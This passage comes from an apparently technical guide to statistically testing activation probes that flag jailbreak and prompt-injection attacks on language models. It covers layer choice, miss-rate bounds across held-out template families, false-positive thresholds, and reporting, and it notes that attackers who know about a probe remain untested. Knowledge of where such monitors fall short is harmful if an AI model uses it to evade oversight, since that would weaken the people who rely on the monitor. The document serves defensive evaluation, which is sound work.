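For a 32-layer model, the first step requires 448 probes, which is practical because the developer can store the activations once and reuse them. The same inner loop can choose the readout position, the pooling rule and the classifier. But if the developer makes any choice after looking at the last six families, those families become selection data, and the final test needs new ones.

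Six final families support only the 39% bound. To use all 20, the developer can run nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure with a different group set aside each time until every family has been in a final test once. If none of the 20 fails, the bound falls to about 14%, though it again describes the procedure and not one particular probe. The repeats may also choose different layers. If the chosen layer varies between 10 and 27, the data don't support preferring any depth.

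Comparing two layers takes fewer families than bounding the miss rate, because both layers face the same attacks. Miller recommends analysing such paired differences, by cluster if the questions come in groups. A simple version counts the families on which the deeper layer does better. If depth made no difference, the deeper layer would win on all of five families about 3% of the time (1/32), so five wins out of five would be fair evidence that it is better. In Fomin's layer comparison, layer 27 beat layer 19 on four of five attack datasets (BIPIA, LLMail, Mosscap, InjecAgent and HarmBench). At least four wins would occur by chance 19% of the time, so the count gives only weak support for the deeper layer, although the average gain looked large.

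### Harmless text in the same templates

Each held-out template should also carry harmless requests, ideally as many as harmful ones. The template is the unit here too, so many harmless notices in one wrapper can't replace notices in several wrappers, even with a pool as large as the 80 that Kale and Vishwanath wrote for their look-alikes.

The developer should set the threshold on harmless traffic before looking at any final results. Clustering affects this step as well. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 partial reasoning traces from 500 questions. For setting a cutoff, these were worth about 812 independent traces by one estimate and about 1,300 by another. Likewise, 10,000 tool outputs from a hundred documents may fix a 1% false-positive rate much less precisely than 10,000 independent outputs would. Sampling from more documents, users and days helps more than taking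 more outputs from the same ones.

### Reporting the result

For each template, the report should list the number of attacks caught, the number of harmless requests flagged, and the AUROC for separating attacks from harmless requests. It should give the worst template as much attention as the average. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which for a probe means writing "300 prompts in 6 templates". The report should also state which layer was probed, how many layers the model has, how the developer chose the layer, and where the templates came from.

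Counts need a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, so this is a rate per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses out of all 1,640, which is closer to what users would experience. A probe test that samples several replies to each prompt can cause the same confusion.

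The developer also has to decide beforehand what counts as failing on a template, for instance catching fewer than 45 of 50 attacks. "The probe generalises to unseen jailbreaks" is then too broad for a clean result on six templates. An accurate claim, with invented figures, would be:

We tested the probe at layer 14 of 32, with a threshold that flags 1% of our ordinary traffic, on six template families that we had not used for training or for choosing the layer. In each family, it caught at least 45 of 50 harmful requests and flagged at most 3 of 50 harmless ones. All six families came from public jailbreak collections. If they were a random sample of the families in those collections, the probe could still fail this test on up to 39% of the families there. We have not tested it against attackers who know about it.
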